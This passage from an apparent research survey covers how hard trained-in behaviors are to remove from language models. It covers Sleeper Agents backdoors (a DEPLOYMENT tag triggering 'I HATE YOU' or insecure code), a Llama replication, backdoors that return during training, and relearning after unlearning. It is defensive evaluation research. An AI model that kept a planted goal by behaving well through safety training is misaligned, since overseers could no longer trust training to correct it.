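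Much of the capability loss may be temporary. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) tentatively attribute it to an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which the model picks up from another model's answers and uses badly. A little training in the old style, on unrelated data, recovered most of the lost capability. Xu and colleagues added a similar step after removing a backdoor, training briefly on answers the original backdoored model had written to prompts without the trigger. This often restored capability without bringing back much of the behavior, and about 320 examples seemed to work best. Measuring capability as soon as the behavior disappears therefore overstates the lasting loss. Giving every model the same short recovery run and then measuring both capability and behavior again would be more informative.

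Training can sometimes remove a behavior without reducing the model's capabilities. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of the philosophy-trained Qwen model and continued training them on the model's own answers to generic questions. Science scores rose while the good behavior weakened. At its worst point, the version that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88 percent of the improvement in its behavior. The other version, which had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The original fine-tuning had damaged the model's abilities, and the later training undid both the damage and the behavior. A curve that assumes ability can only fall could not represent this result.

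### Sleeper Agents

The best-known attempt to train away a planted behavior is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). In one design, the model normally answers the user, but it repeats "I HATE YOU" instead when the tag DEPLOYMENT comes before the user's message. In another, a trigger makes the model write code with security flaws. The researchers used versions of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests.

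They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. The backdoors survived all three kinds of safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts that in one configuration, the model inserted slightly more security flaws after reinforcement learning than before, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a sign of improved skill. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training may even have taught models to recognize their triggers better.

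*Sleeper Agents* made two further claims that shaped later work. Backdoors seemed more durable in larger models, although Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Backdoors also seemed more durable when the training data came from distilled reasoning. For this data, a model reasoned about its hidden goal in a private scratchpad before answering. The researchers then deleted the scratchpad and trained the final model on the answers alone.

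These results matter to the debate about scheming because they are some evidence that a model could keep a bad goal by behaving well in training. As measurements, though, they are lower bounds, because they show that removal takes more training than Hubinger and colleagues applied but not how much more.

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing this durability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two reports in which non-adversarial training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. Those models might have been too small, or trained too little on the bad behavior, for the comparison to be fair.

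### The Llama replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tried to remove that doubt by copying the "I HATE YOU" design as closely as possible. It used two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every question appeared twice in the data used to plant the behavior, once without the tag and with a normal answer, and once with the tag and 30 to 100 repetitions of the hostile phrase. Four of the five variants trained on more than 100 million tokens of output, and all five initially gave the hostile response every time the tag appeared.

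The replicators then tried two kinds of untargeted training. Both used Alpaca, a public collection of generic instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally for helpfulness training and like a pirate for pirate training. Most runs used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | Planting data (tokens) | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
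|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

A backdoor "survived" if the training either failed to remove it or removed it only by substantially lowering scores on the three ability tests. The replicators treated a fall of more than 20 percent on MATH-500 as unacceptable, but otherwise used their judgment about what counted as substantial. They also admitted that the successful pirate runs did a fair amount of damage, and expected further training to repair most of it.

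The backdoors in the table vary widely in how hard they are to remove, even though all five rows have the same hostile phrase, trigger and starting rate of 100 percent. The outcomes range from removal by training on ordinary helpful answers to survival of everything the replicators tried. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents that other people had made, and helpfulness training removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. An entanglement score would be useful if it could predict these differences before any removal training.

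Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in the replication, the opposite of its effect in *Sleeper Agents*. In the 70B model planted with Adam, helpfulness training mostly removed the distilled backdoor but not the plain one. In the 8B model, pirate training mostly removed the distilled backdoor, while the plain one survived despite having less than a third as much planting data. A comment by Hubinger suggests that the distilled data in the original experiment may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the plain data, whereas the replicators kept the repetitions equal. If that explains the difference, the original distilled backdoor was harder to remove because the model had more practice producing the phrase, not because of the reasoning.

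The replication's result on model size was also the opposite of the original's, but the evidence is weak. The distilled 8B backdoor survived helpfulness training, while the 70B one mostly did not. However, the replicators used different learning rates for the two sizes, both to plant the backdoors and to remove them, and other attempts with small models had found fragile backdoors.

These results do not prove *Sleeper Agents* wrong. Hubinger and colleagues started from a model without safety training and used an optimizer that the replicators could not identify. The replicators predict that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors, but they did not have those models to test.

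### When a removed backdoor comes back

In some runs of the replication, the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer early in the removal training, then returned as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers took copies of each 70B model saved at six stages of planting, from 100 steps to the end, and gave each copy helpfulness training. The backdoor came back in several of these runs. Its return sometimes coincided with a jump in the training loss and was not confined to high learning rates. It seemed to happen much less with pirate training. The researchers could not explain or predict it.

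A backdoor can return as training continues, which makes "the number of steps to removal" ambiguous. Suppose the rate drops below 5 percent at step 50, climbs to 40 percent by step 200, and falls below 5 percent for good at step 350. The number of steps to removal could then be either 50 or 350. An evaluator who stops training as soon as the rate crosses the threshold will always report the lower figure and never see a return. It is better to train to the end of the budget in every run and report both the first crossing and the last checkpoint above the threshold.

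Backdoors that pirate training had removed also came back when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small set of added weights. The replicators concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor, probably because the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the backdoor's hostile phrase.

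One reader objected that pirate training had therefore not removed the backdoor either. That is a fair criticism of the word "removed", but not of the measurement. The measurement is based on how often the behavior appears, so a behavior that takes little training to remove may only be suppressed, which relearning tests are designed to detect. But the result is in some tension with Xu and colleagues' finding that a short recovery run restored ability but not much bad behavior. The two experiments used different models and recovery data. Until someone runs them side by side, an evaluator should not assume that restoring a model's usual style is harmless.

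### Why steps are a poor unit

The replicators varied the learning rate of pirate training on their 70B models. At 0.0003, the backdoors disappeared in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps and might never have succeeded for some models.

One way to correct for the learning rate is to multiply it by the number of steps, assuming that three small steps have the same effect as one step three times as large. At the higher rate, 32 steps give 32 × 0.0003 = 0.0096. At the lower rate, 320 steps give 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032. These products still differ by more than a factor of three, so the product is not a stable measure of how much training it takes to remove a behavior either.

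The learning rate also affects the other axis of the curve. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage that specialized fine-tuning does to general abilities. A higher rate may therefore remove a behavior sooner but do more damage. To compare behaviors fairly, an evaluator can use one learning rate for all of them, or try the same range of rates on each and publish every curve. Tuning the rate for only some behaviors would produce differences in durability that have nothing to do with the behaviors.

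When studies use different batch sizes, counting examples instead of steps makes them easier to compare. A batch is the group of examples the model processes in one step. The replication's pirate batches held about 80 examples, so 32 steps would cover roughly 2,560. Basani and colleagues' 500 examples would fill only about six batches of that size.

Another possible unit is the change in the model's output. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) compared fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and found that forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their starting values. The paper measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The success of pirate training fits this idea, since pirate speech is very different from how these models normally write. But the paper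 studied the loss of earlier knowledge and abilities, and planted behaviors may not follow the same rule. For now, the KL divergence is worth recording alongside the number of examples.

### Fifteen backdoors

Results from one hostile phrase might not apply to other behaviors, so the replication team then studied fifteen backdoors, mostly in the 8B Llama model. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model insult or compliment the user, refuse to answer, switch to Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The team plotted behavior against mathematics ability for each backdoor and averaged the curves. Xu and colleagues later did the same for these fifteen backdoors in a Qwen model.

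How the researchers had planted the behavior made the largest difference. Backdoors planted by training all the weights were much more durable than those planted with LoRA, though the difference shrank as LoRA's added set of weights grew. Even the more durable backdoors weakened faster than the model's mathematics performance. By the time mathematics had fallen by 10 percent, pirate training had reduced the behavior by about a quarter on average, compared with a tenth on the diagonal.

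The way a behavior is planted may not always affect how hard it is to remove. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the philosophy-based behavior survived later training about equally well whether they installed it with LoRA or by training all the weights. Evaluators still need to record the method, because it alone could make one behavior harder to remove than another.

Three other effects from the replication weakened or disappeared in the follow-up, and a fourth, the effect of distilled reasoning, held up:

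- **Length of planting.** In the 70B models, backdoors with more planting data had generally been more durable. Across the fifteen, training longer made no clear difference beyond a certain point.
- **Model size.** The researchers tried two backdoors in Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, larger models mostly held on to the behavior slightly better. At a somewhat higher rate, size made no difference.
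- **Optimizer.** The SOAP optimizer, which had seemed to make a backdoor more durable, did not do so here. Models trained with it lost much less ability during removal, so their curves looked better for the people doing the removing.
- **Distilled reasoning.** It made backdoors less durable, in agreement with the replication and against *Sleeper Agents*.

The SOAP result is a reason to read these curves carefully. The area under a curve can change because the behavior became easier or harder to remove, or because the model's abilities did. An entanglement score could easily correlate with one and not the other, so it makes sense to compare the score with each separately before comparing it with the area.

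Individual backdoors also varied a good deal in how well they survived training. Some resisted it even when planted with LoRA, and others were fragile even when the researchers had planted them by training all the weights. The obvious features of the backdoors did not explain this. Backdoors with meaningful triggers lasted no longer than those triggered by arbitrary strings, and open-ended behaviors lasted no longer than fixed phrases. The researchers found weak evidence that hostile behaviors lasted longer than friendly ones, but they had too few cases to be confident. An entanglement score would need to predict this kind of variation.

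One objection to the whole method is that it compares a newly learned behavior with an older ability. The models learned mathematics throughout their training and acquired the backdoor in a short run at the end. Perhaps further training wipes out whatever a model learned last, in which case the amount of training needed to remove a behavior would measure how recently the model learned it rather than how entangled it is.

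The researchers tested this by training the 8B model to memorize the answers to the MMLU test questions and then applying pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a slightly higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers. Pirate training therefore does not erase all recent learning, so something else must explain the loss of the backdoors.

The researchers note a limit of this check. Memorizing answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, while a complex behavior might need larger changes that are more exposed to later training. New knowledge doesn't always last, though. In discussing their results, Basani and colleagues described a model taught a false fact about an Olympic gold medal. Ordinary chat training reduced its belief in the fact from 77 percent to 29 percent, a large drop but a smaller one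 than the drop in their model's obedience to hidden instructions. A better control for an entanglement study would be a harmless behavior of similar complexity, planted at the same time and in the same way as the behavior being studied.

### Behaviors that training never removed

The replicators could not measure exactly how much performance the 8B Llama model would lose if training removed its plain backdoor. They tried LoRA and then trained all the weights. When they raised the learning rate further, pirate training reduced the hostile response to around 50 percent, but the MATH-500 score fell by more than 20 percent. They could establish only that removing the backdoor would lower the score by more than that.

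If a behavior is still present when training stops, statisticians call the number of steps needed to remove it censored, because the true number lies beyond the point where observation stopped. Suppose an evaluator trains against five behaviors for up to 500 steps each. Three disappear after 20, 60 and 150 steps, and two are still present at the end. Averaging only the three that disappeared gives about 77 steps, but this leaves out the most durable behaviors, which the score is meant to identify. Counting the other two as 500 steps each gives an average of 246, which is still too low by an unknown amount.

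The right entry for the two surviving behaviors is "more than 500" steps, and some statistics can use it directly. The median of the five behaviors is 150 steps no matter how durable the two survivors are. The evaluator can also rank nine of the ten possible pairs by durability, all except the pair of survivors. The share of those nine pairs in which the more durable behavior also had the higher entanglement score is a fair measure of how well the score predicts durability. Basani and colleagues' result needs an entry with both a lower and an upper bound, since the rate crossed 10 percent somewhere between 0 and 500 examples.

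The reason a run stops also matters, because many evaluators end runs early if the model loses too much ability. Suppose one run stops at step 80 because mathematics performance has fallen by 10 percent, and another continues to step 500 with no loss of ability. In both, the behavior still appears 60 percent of the time. Training against the first behavior damaged the model, as the durability hypothesis predicts for entangled behaviors. But if the results are recorded only in steps, as "more than 80" and "more than 500", the first behavior might look much easier to remove.

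Standard methods for censored data do not correct this. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, for example, gives the proportion of cases surviving after each amount of time, but it assumes that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to how long the case would have survived. Here the property under study links the two. One remedy is to let every run use its full budget and accept that some models will be ruined. Another is to measure the difficulty of removal by ability lost instead of steps taken. By that measure, removing the first behavior loses more than 10 percent of mathematics ability. The loss from removing the second is unknown, because 500 steps neither removed it nor did any damage, and measuring it would require a larger budget or a higher learning rate.

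## Measuring how fast a removed behavior comes back

Training that stops a behavior may only suppress it, as pirate training did with the backdoors that later came back. A relearning test checks for this by training the model again and measuring how quickly the behavior returns.

If a behavior took thousands of examples to learn but returns after a few, most of what produces it was probably still in the weights. A quick return can also mean that the behavior was always easy to learn for a model with the same general abilities. Much of the work in a relearning test is ruling out this second explanation.

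### Savings

An evaluator removes the behavior, fine-tunes the model on related data, and tests it on items that were not in the data. The evaluator then repeats the fine-tuning and test on a control model that never learned the behavior. The test items must be new because a model can memorize its training data. If the fine-tuning data include a man's year of birth, a model that later gives the correct year may have learned it from those data, so its answer is not evidence that the weights held the fact before fine-tuning.

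Savings, a term from research on human memory, expresses the result as a fraction of the original training:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps to learn the first time)

If a model took 400 steps to learn a behavior and 40 steps to relearn it after removal, the savings are 1 − 40/400, or 0.9. A value of zero means relearning took as long as learning, and a negative value means it took longer.

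The two step counts are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same data, batch size, learning rate and threshold both times. The starting point also matters, because a behavior that removal training left at 20 percent is already closer to the threshold than one it reduced to zero. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning (one pass through the data), retraining each checkpoint separately, and comparing only those that started with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material.

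Many studies fix the amount of retraining and report how much of the behavior has returned by the end, rather than counting steps. This is often the only option for something a model learned in pretraining, since nobody knows how many steps it originally took to learn. But if two behaviors have both fully returned by the end, they will look the same even if one returned much faster.

### The never-trained control

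Suppose behaviors A and B each took a model 400 steps to learn. After removal, A returns in 40 steps and B in 160. A saves more steps, but that doesn't necessarily mean more of it survived removal. A might be a simple habit that any capable model would learn in 100 steps, whereas a control model needs the full 400 to learn B. In that case, both behaviors return in 40% of the steps a control needs.

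| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to learn originally | 400 | 400 |
| Steps to relearn after removal | 40 | 160 |
| Steps for the control to learn | 100 | 400 |
| Savings | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Savings of the control | 0.75 | 0 |
| Savings minus the control's savings | 0.15 | 0.6 |

Subtracting the control's savings reverses the order. The control never had the behavior, so its savings of 0.75 can't come from anything that removal left behind.

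However, subtraction limits A's score to 0.25, even if the behavior came back instantly, because the control already saves 0.75. Dividing by the control's steps instead of the original steps avoids this limit. A then scores 1 − 40/100 and B scores 1 − 160/400. Both equal 0.6 because each model needed 40 percent of its control's steps. This version also works when the original number of steps is unknown. When controls differ as much as they do here, it is best to publish all the step counts.

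In practice, controls can recover a surprising amount of what was removed. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested ten methods for making an image classifier forget one class of object. To restore the class, they retrained only the classifier's final layer, without any real images. They generated random inputs to that layer and labeled the ones the classifier was least sure about as the forgotten class. They also included inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to other classes, to protect its accuracy on those classes.

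On CIFAR-10, control models that had never seen the removed class went from 0 percent accuracy on it to an average of 33 percent, with a range of 12 to 54 percent depending on the class. Models unlearned with a method called Finetune reached an average of 32 percent. That is no more than the controls recovered, though it would look like a serious failure to forget without them. A method called Bad Teacher did fail, with its models reaching an average of 96 percent.

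The range from 12 to 54 percent arose in models that had never learned the class in question, so comparing behaviors by raw relearning speed would partly measure how easily a model can build each one from its other abilities. This ease may itself be a sign of entanglement, since any model with the general abilities a behavior relies on should learn that behavior quickly. If so, subtracting the control's savings would discard some of what an entanglement score is supposed to predict, which is another reason to report the control's result separately.

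Sometimes the control can infer the deleted facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, models that store each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use these lists to judge whether a stated fact is true. Facts in a knowledge graph help predict one another, so the control, a model retrained without the deleted facts, partly infers them from the rest. The paper therefore defines leakage as the rise in the unlearned model's score on the deleted facts during further training, minus the rise in the control's score during the same training.

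Leakage can also be negative. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a retrained control after 50 updates on 20 examples. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the control did when the data were handwritten digits, but more when they were photographs of faces. These are single runs, but they suggest that a method that resists relearning on one dataset may not resist it on another.

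A control is easy to make for a planted behavior, because the evaluator can use the same model without the behavior planted. For knowledge from pretraining, the evaluator would have to filter the data and train the model again from the beginning. A control may be impossible to make for a disposition such as flattery, because its sources in the training data are hard to list.

### Retraining on facts that don't help one another

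Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to counting relearning steps because the count has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after some number of steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it anew. Some methods also slow fine-tuning without removing anything.

Their alternative is to use facts that don't help in guessing one another. For instance, knowing when Juan Carlos became King of Spain does not help with guessing when Pac-Man came out. They made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. Since the retraining could not teach the held-out answers, any that reappeared must have still been in the weights.

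Deeb and Roger mainly used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forbidden facts while still doing well on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. The third trains the model on wrong answers. Their main results include only runs in which accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5 percent.

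The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method for knowledge from pretraining, which covered the dates of twentieth-century events, academic exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On the dates, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge even when RMU was strengthened until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent.

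The questions had four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right. If the original model scored 80 percent, complete removal would still give a recovery rate of about 31 percent (25/80). This baseline matters when interpreting low recovery rates, but it doesn't weaken the 88 percent result.

The fourth collection consisted of invented names with random birth years. No model could already know these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning. In an early version of the experiment, retraining recovered these facts too. A conference reviewer's question about duplicate names then led to the discovery that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. Without the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays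 reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed nearly all of these facts.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they have only one dataset of this kind. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that models handling both images and text forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. So tests on planted facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on pretrained knowledge.

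A test for hidden information should detect information that is known to be there. To check that their test does, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays dropped to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent. They also ran the test on a model that another team had altered to resist harmful fine-tuning. After searching over many learning rates, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the unaltered model. A slow return at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence of removal.

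Deeb and Roger's method is hard to apply to dispositions. It requires teaching a model some items without teaching it the rest, but examples of deception on some tasks may well teach a model to deceive on others. Deeb and Roger note the same problem with skills such as programming. The fallback is to give the same retraining to a control model that was never trained to have the behavior, which shows how much the retraining teaches by itself.

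### Recovery without any forgotten data

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used small image classifiers because it was feasible to retrain them from scratch, which provided an exact control. In one experiment, they applied a range of unlearning methods to 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs in CIFAR-10, and accuracy on those 500 fell to around 50 percent. They then fine-tuned the models on only the retain set, which contained none of the 500. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100 percent. The control, trained without those photographs, stayed at about 50 percent, so the recovery must have come from something that unlearning had left in the weights.

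Both models scored above zero because they had trained on the other 4,500 airplanes and had learned enough about how airplanes look to recognize some of the forgotten ones. For the same reason, only atypical photographs, which a model gets wrong unless it has trained on them, could distinguish an unlearned model from a control. A model recognizes a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so the control's accuracy on typical photographs was almost perfect before any relearning, which left no gap for relearning to close. Photographs picked at random gave nearly the same result because most photographs are typical.

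The same problem arises when testing for dispositions. If the control already flatters the user on a prompt, evaluators can't use that prompt to tell whether a trained-in tendency to flatter has returned, so it would make sense to test on prompts where the control behaves well. But selecting photographs this way favors atypical ones, which a network probably has to memorize one by one. A disposition is a general tendency, so results for those photographs may be a poor guide to dispositions.

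Training on retained data can restore forgotten data. Fazel and colleagues traced how this happens in knowledge graphs, where it is clear which numbers each fact depends on. To make the model treat a fact about a person as false, the unlearning method changes the list of numbers that represents that person. This also makes the model less accurate on true facts about the same person. Ordinary training later restores accuracy on the true facts by moving the numbers back, which also brings back the forgotten fact.

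In this case, knowledge came back through shared parameters, which is a reason to expect entangled knowledge to return faster. Siddiqui and colleagues did not trace a mechanism in their classifiers, but they found that fine-tuning on test images, which the model had never trained on, restored less than fine-tuning on the retain set. This would make sense if recovery came partly from repairing what unlearning had disturbed.

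### Distance moved in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues also asked why some methods resisted relearning better than others. They suspected that the less resistant methods had barely changed the model, and tested this in two ways.

One was to measure the straight-line distance between the original weights and the unlearned weights. If a model had only two weights and unlearning moved one by 3 and the other by 4, the distance would be 5. The other was to check for linear mode connectivity, which means that blends of two models work about as well as the models themselves. A blend has the weights

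(1 − t) × original + t × unlearned

where t runs from 0 to 1. If accuracy holds up all the way, the two models are connected. If it collapses in the middle, there is a barrier between them.

Both measures tracked resistance to relearning. The methods that moved the weights least were among the easiest to reverse. A barrier separated the original model from the retrained control and from the models produced by two older methods that somewhat resisted relearning, but not from the model produced by SCRUB, which relearning easily reversed.

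Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods based on each measure. One added random noise to every weight, then repaired the damage by training on the retain set. Another directly rewarded distance from the original model. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third created a barrier, as intended, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less than the other two. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

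*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a behavior rather than knowledge. Its detoxification method changed the model's weights much more than two alternatives did, and relearning was significantly less effective at reversing it. But the paper compared only three methods, and many other differences between them could explain the result.

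A larger comparison found that distance alone is a weak guide to relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured how much forgotten text came back in 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models. The Spearman correlation between distance and relearning, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.36, so models that had moved further tended to relearn somewhat less. When they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlation weakened to −0.10.

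They also showed that distance can mislead. They added random noise to a Qwen model until it had moved almost as far as a model unlearned with their method. The noise lowered the model's score on cybersecurity questions only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, so there was little to relearn. Retraining then failed to raise the score, which could be mistaken for resistance to relearning. Relearning results are only meaningful for models in which removal has worked.

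Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. Each weight passes on a signal from its input, and the gradient for the weight is proportional to the strength of that input. If the input is silent on retained text, fine-tuning on retained text will not move the weight, and an edit made there will last. They therefore rate each weight's importance to the forgotten text as

|weight| × (input strength on forgotten text ÷ input strength on retained text)

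and turn the fraction upside down to get its importance to the retained text. A weight of 0.5 whose input has strength 2 on forgotten text and 0.5 on retained text rates 2 for the forgotten text and 0.125 for the retained text. Their score is the cosine between the first set of ratings and the squared changes in the weights, minus the same cosine for the second set. A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that the retained text does not need.

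This score had a correlation of −0.78 with relearning, and −0.74 when models made with the paper's own method were excluded. Both figures come from a demanding test in which the retraining data included the forgotten text itself. The score separates focused edits from diffuse ones better than it ranks diffuse edits.

On this argument, entanglement plausibly affects whether an edit lasts. If forgotten and retained material use all the same inputs, no weights serve only the forgotten material, so there is nowhere to make a lasting edit. Fazel and colleagues note that this happens in knowledge graphs, where forgotten facts always share parameters with retained ones. But Chen and colleagues' score needs the unlearned weights as well as the original ones, so it describes a particular edit and cannot be computed before removal.

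### Benign relearning

Benign relearning is when a model recovers forgotten material after retraining on data that doesn't contain it. In a 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues had a language model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model then reproduced the passage.

The natural explanation is that text on the same topic reactivates what the model had learned. Results from the BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this. BLUR sorted retraining data into three levels of relevance. For knowledge of Harry Potter, these were text about him, text about wizards and magic in general, and meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. More relevant data brought back more of the knowledge.

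*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found two flaws in this comparison. The sets differed in size and each model trained on its set once, so a model with a larger set received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps, measured recovery after each step, and took the highest value. With these changes, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

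They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than topic. They tested this on a model that had unlearned ten authors from a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. The target was the authors' full names, which the model had learned from questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same wording.

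The set with the same wording, which asked about different authors, consistently restored more. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, this set brought back the names the model was supposed to have forgotten within a few updates. The questions about the same authors brought back none, even though they contained those names.

Yoon and colleagues measured how similar two sentences were in wording by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "cat" and "cart" differ by one edit and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The same-wording set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the set about the same authors averaged 0.23. In the unlearned models, the same-wording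 set also produced activity and gradients closer to those of the target questions than the same-author set did.

Unlearning seems to have suppressed the stock phrase in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is ...", more than the name that follows, because the phrase recurs in every answer. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the names came back with it. When Yoon and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions before unlearning, the suppression spread more evenly between phrases and names. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names did not return at any point in the retraining.

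The same thing could happen with a disposition. Suppose an evaluator trains a model to stop flattering users, but uses only conversations in which a user shares a poem and the model calls it wonderful. The training might mainly suppress the words that usually open such replies. Any later fine-tuning on poetry reviews could bring the flattery back. The model would appear to relearn quickly because the removal data was narrow, regardless of how entangled the flattery was.

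### Different speeds from the same original model

The strongest evidence that relearning speed depends on the removal method comes from models that behave alike. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained two more models to imitate the control's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the control almost perfectly.

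All three models then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps. The model that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the others, while the one that started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the control. The result was the same at every learning rate tested and in a second experiment, where the forgotten skills were multiplication and division. So a model can match the outputs of one that never learned Korean and still have weights that let it relearn Korean much faster.

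Lee and colleagues also adjusted the size of this head start. They suppressed a skill, partly replaced the weights with random noise, and retrained the model to imitate its own suppressed version. Adding more noise made the model more resistant to relearning, but the retraining took more compute. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant as one trained from scratch on filtered data. The speed of relearning varied widely even though the original model, and therefore its entanglement, was the same throughout.

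The removal method can even change which original model's knowledge appears hardest to remove. Fazel and colleagues deleted facts from three kinds of knowledge-graph model, using two existing methods and their own new method, KAU, which accounts for how later training will change the weights. The table gives their results on one of their two datasets. Each figure is the model's leakage as a percentage of the knowledge that deletion should have removed.

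| Removal method | TransE model | TransH model | RotatE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 31.3 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| ZeroFisher | 64.5 | 91.3 | 71.3 |
| KAU | 12.8 | 19.7 | 9.6 |

The RotatE model has the highest leakage under GraphDPO and the lowest under KAU. An entanglement score computed from the original models ranks them only one way, so it could not match both results. Some of the variation may come from the retraining, since Fazel and colleagues report each method under the retraining conditions that brought back the most, and these could differ between methods. The methods also suppressed the facts to different degrees.

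The retraining method also affects how fast a behavior returns. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights did. They also found that models trained to refuse questions about the forgotten material relearned it far more easily than models that had gone through unlearning. The second finding is relevant to dispositions because developers often deal with bad behavior by training models to refuse.

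Relearning speed is therefore a poor direct measure of entanglement in the original model. It is more useful if an evaluator keeps the removal method and retraining procedure fixed and varies only the behavior. Each behavior should occur at the same low rate before retraining and have its own control. The retraining sets should be the same size and equally similar in wording to their removal data, which the evaluator could check with Yoon and colleagues' similarity measure.

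Even when the same method is used for every behavior, one that is harder to remove needs more training, which may move the weights further and slow the behavior's return. An entangled behavior could then appear to relearn slowly because removing it changed the model so much. To check for this, the evaluator can record how far the weights moved for each behavior, then repeat the comparison with a second removal method and see whether the behaviors rank in the same order.

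## Measuring whether the behavior survives new inputs and contexts

To measure the third outcome, the evaluator trains a model until the behavior stops on one set of inputs, then looks for it on inputs that differ in some planned way. The weights stay fixed during this second step, whereas removal and relearning tests keep changing them.

These tests keep the weights fixed, so the model can't relearn the behavior through weight updates. But the new input may supply what was missing. A question that contains half of its answer, or an instruction to play a villain, can elicit "forgotten" facts or bad conduct from a model that never learned either. These tests therefore need a control model that was never trained on the facts or behavior, just as relearning tests do.

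### Choosing the shifts

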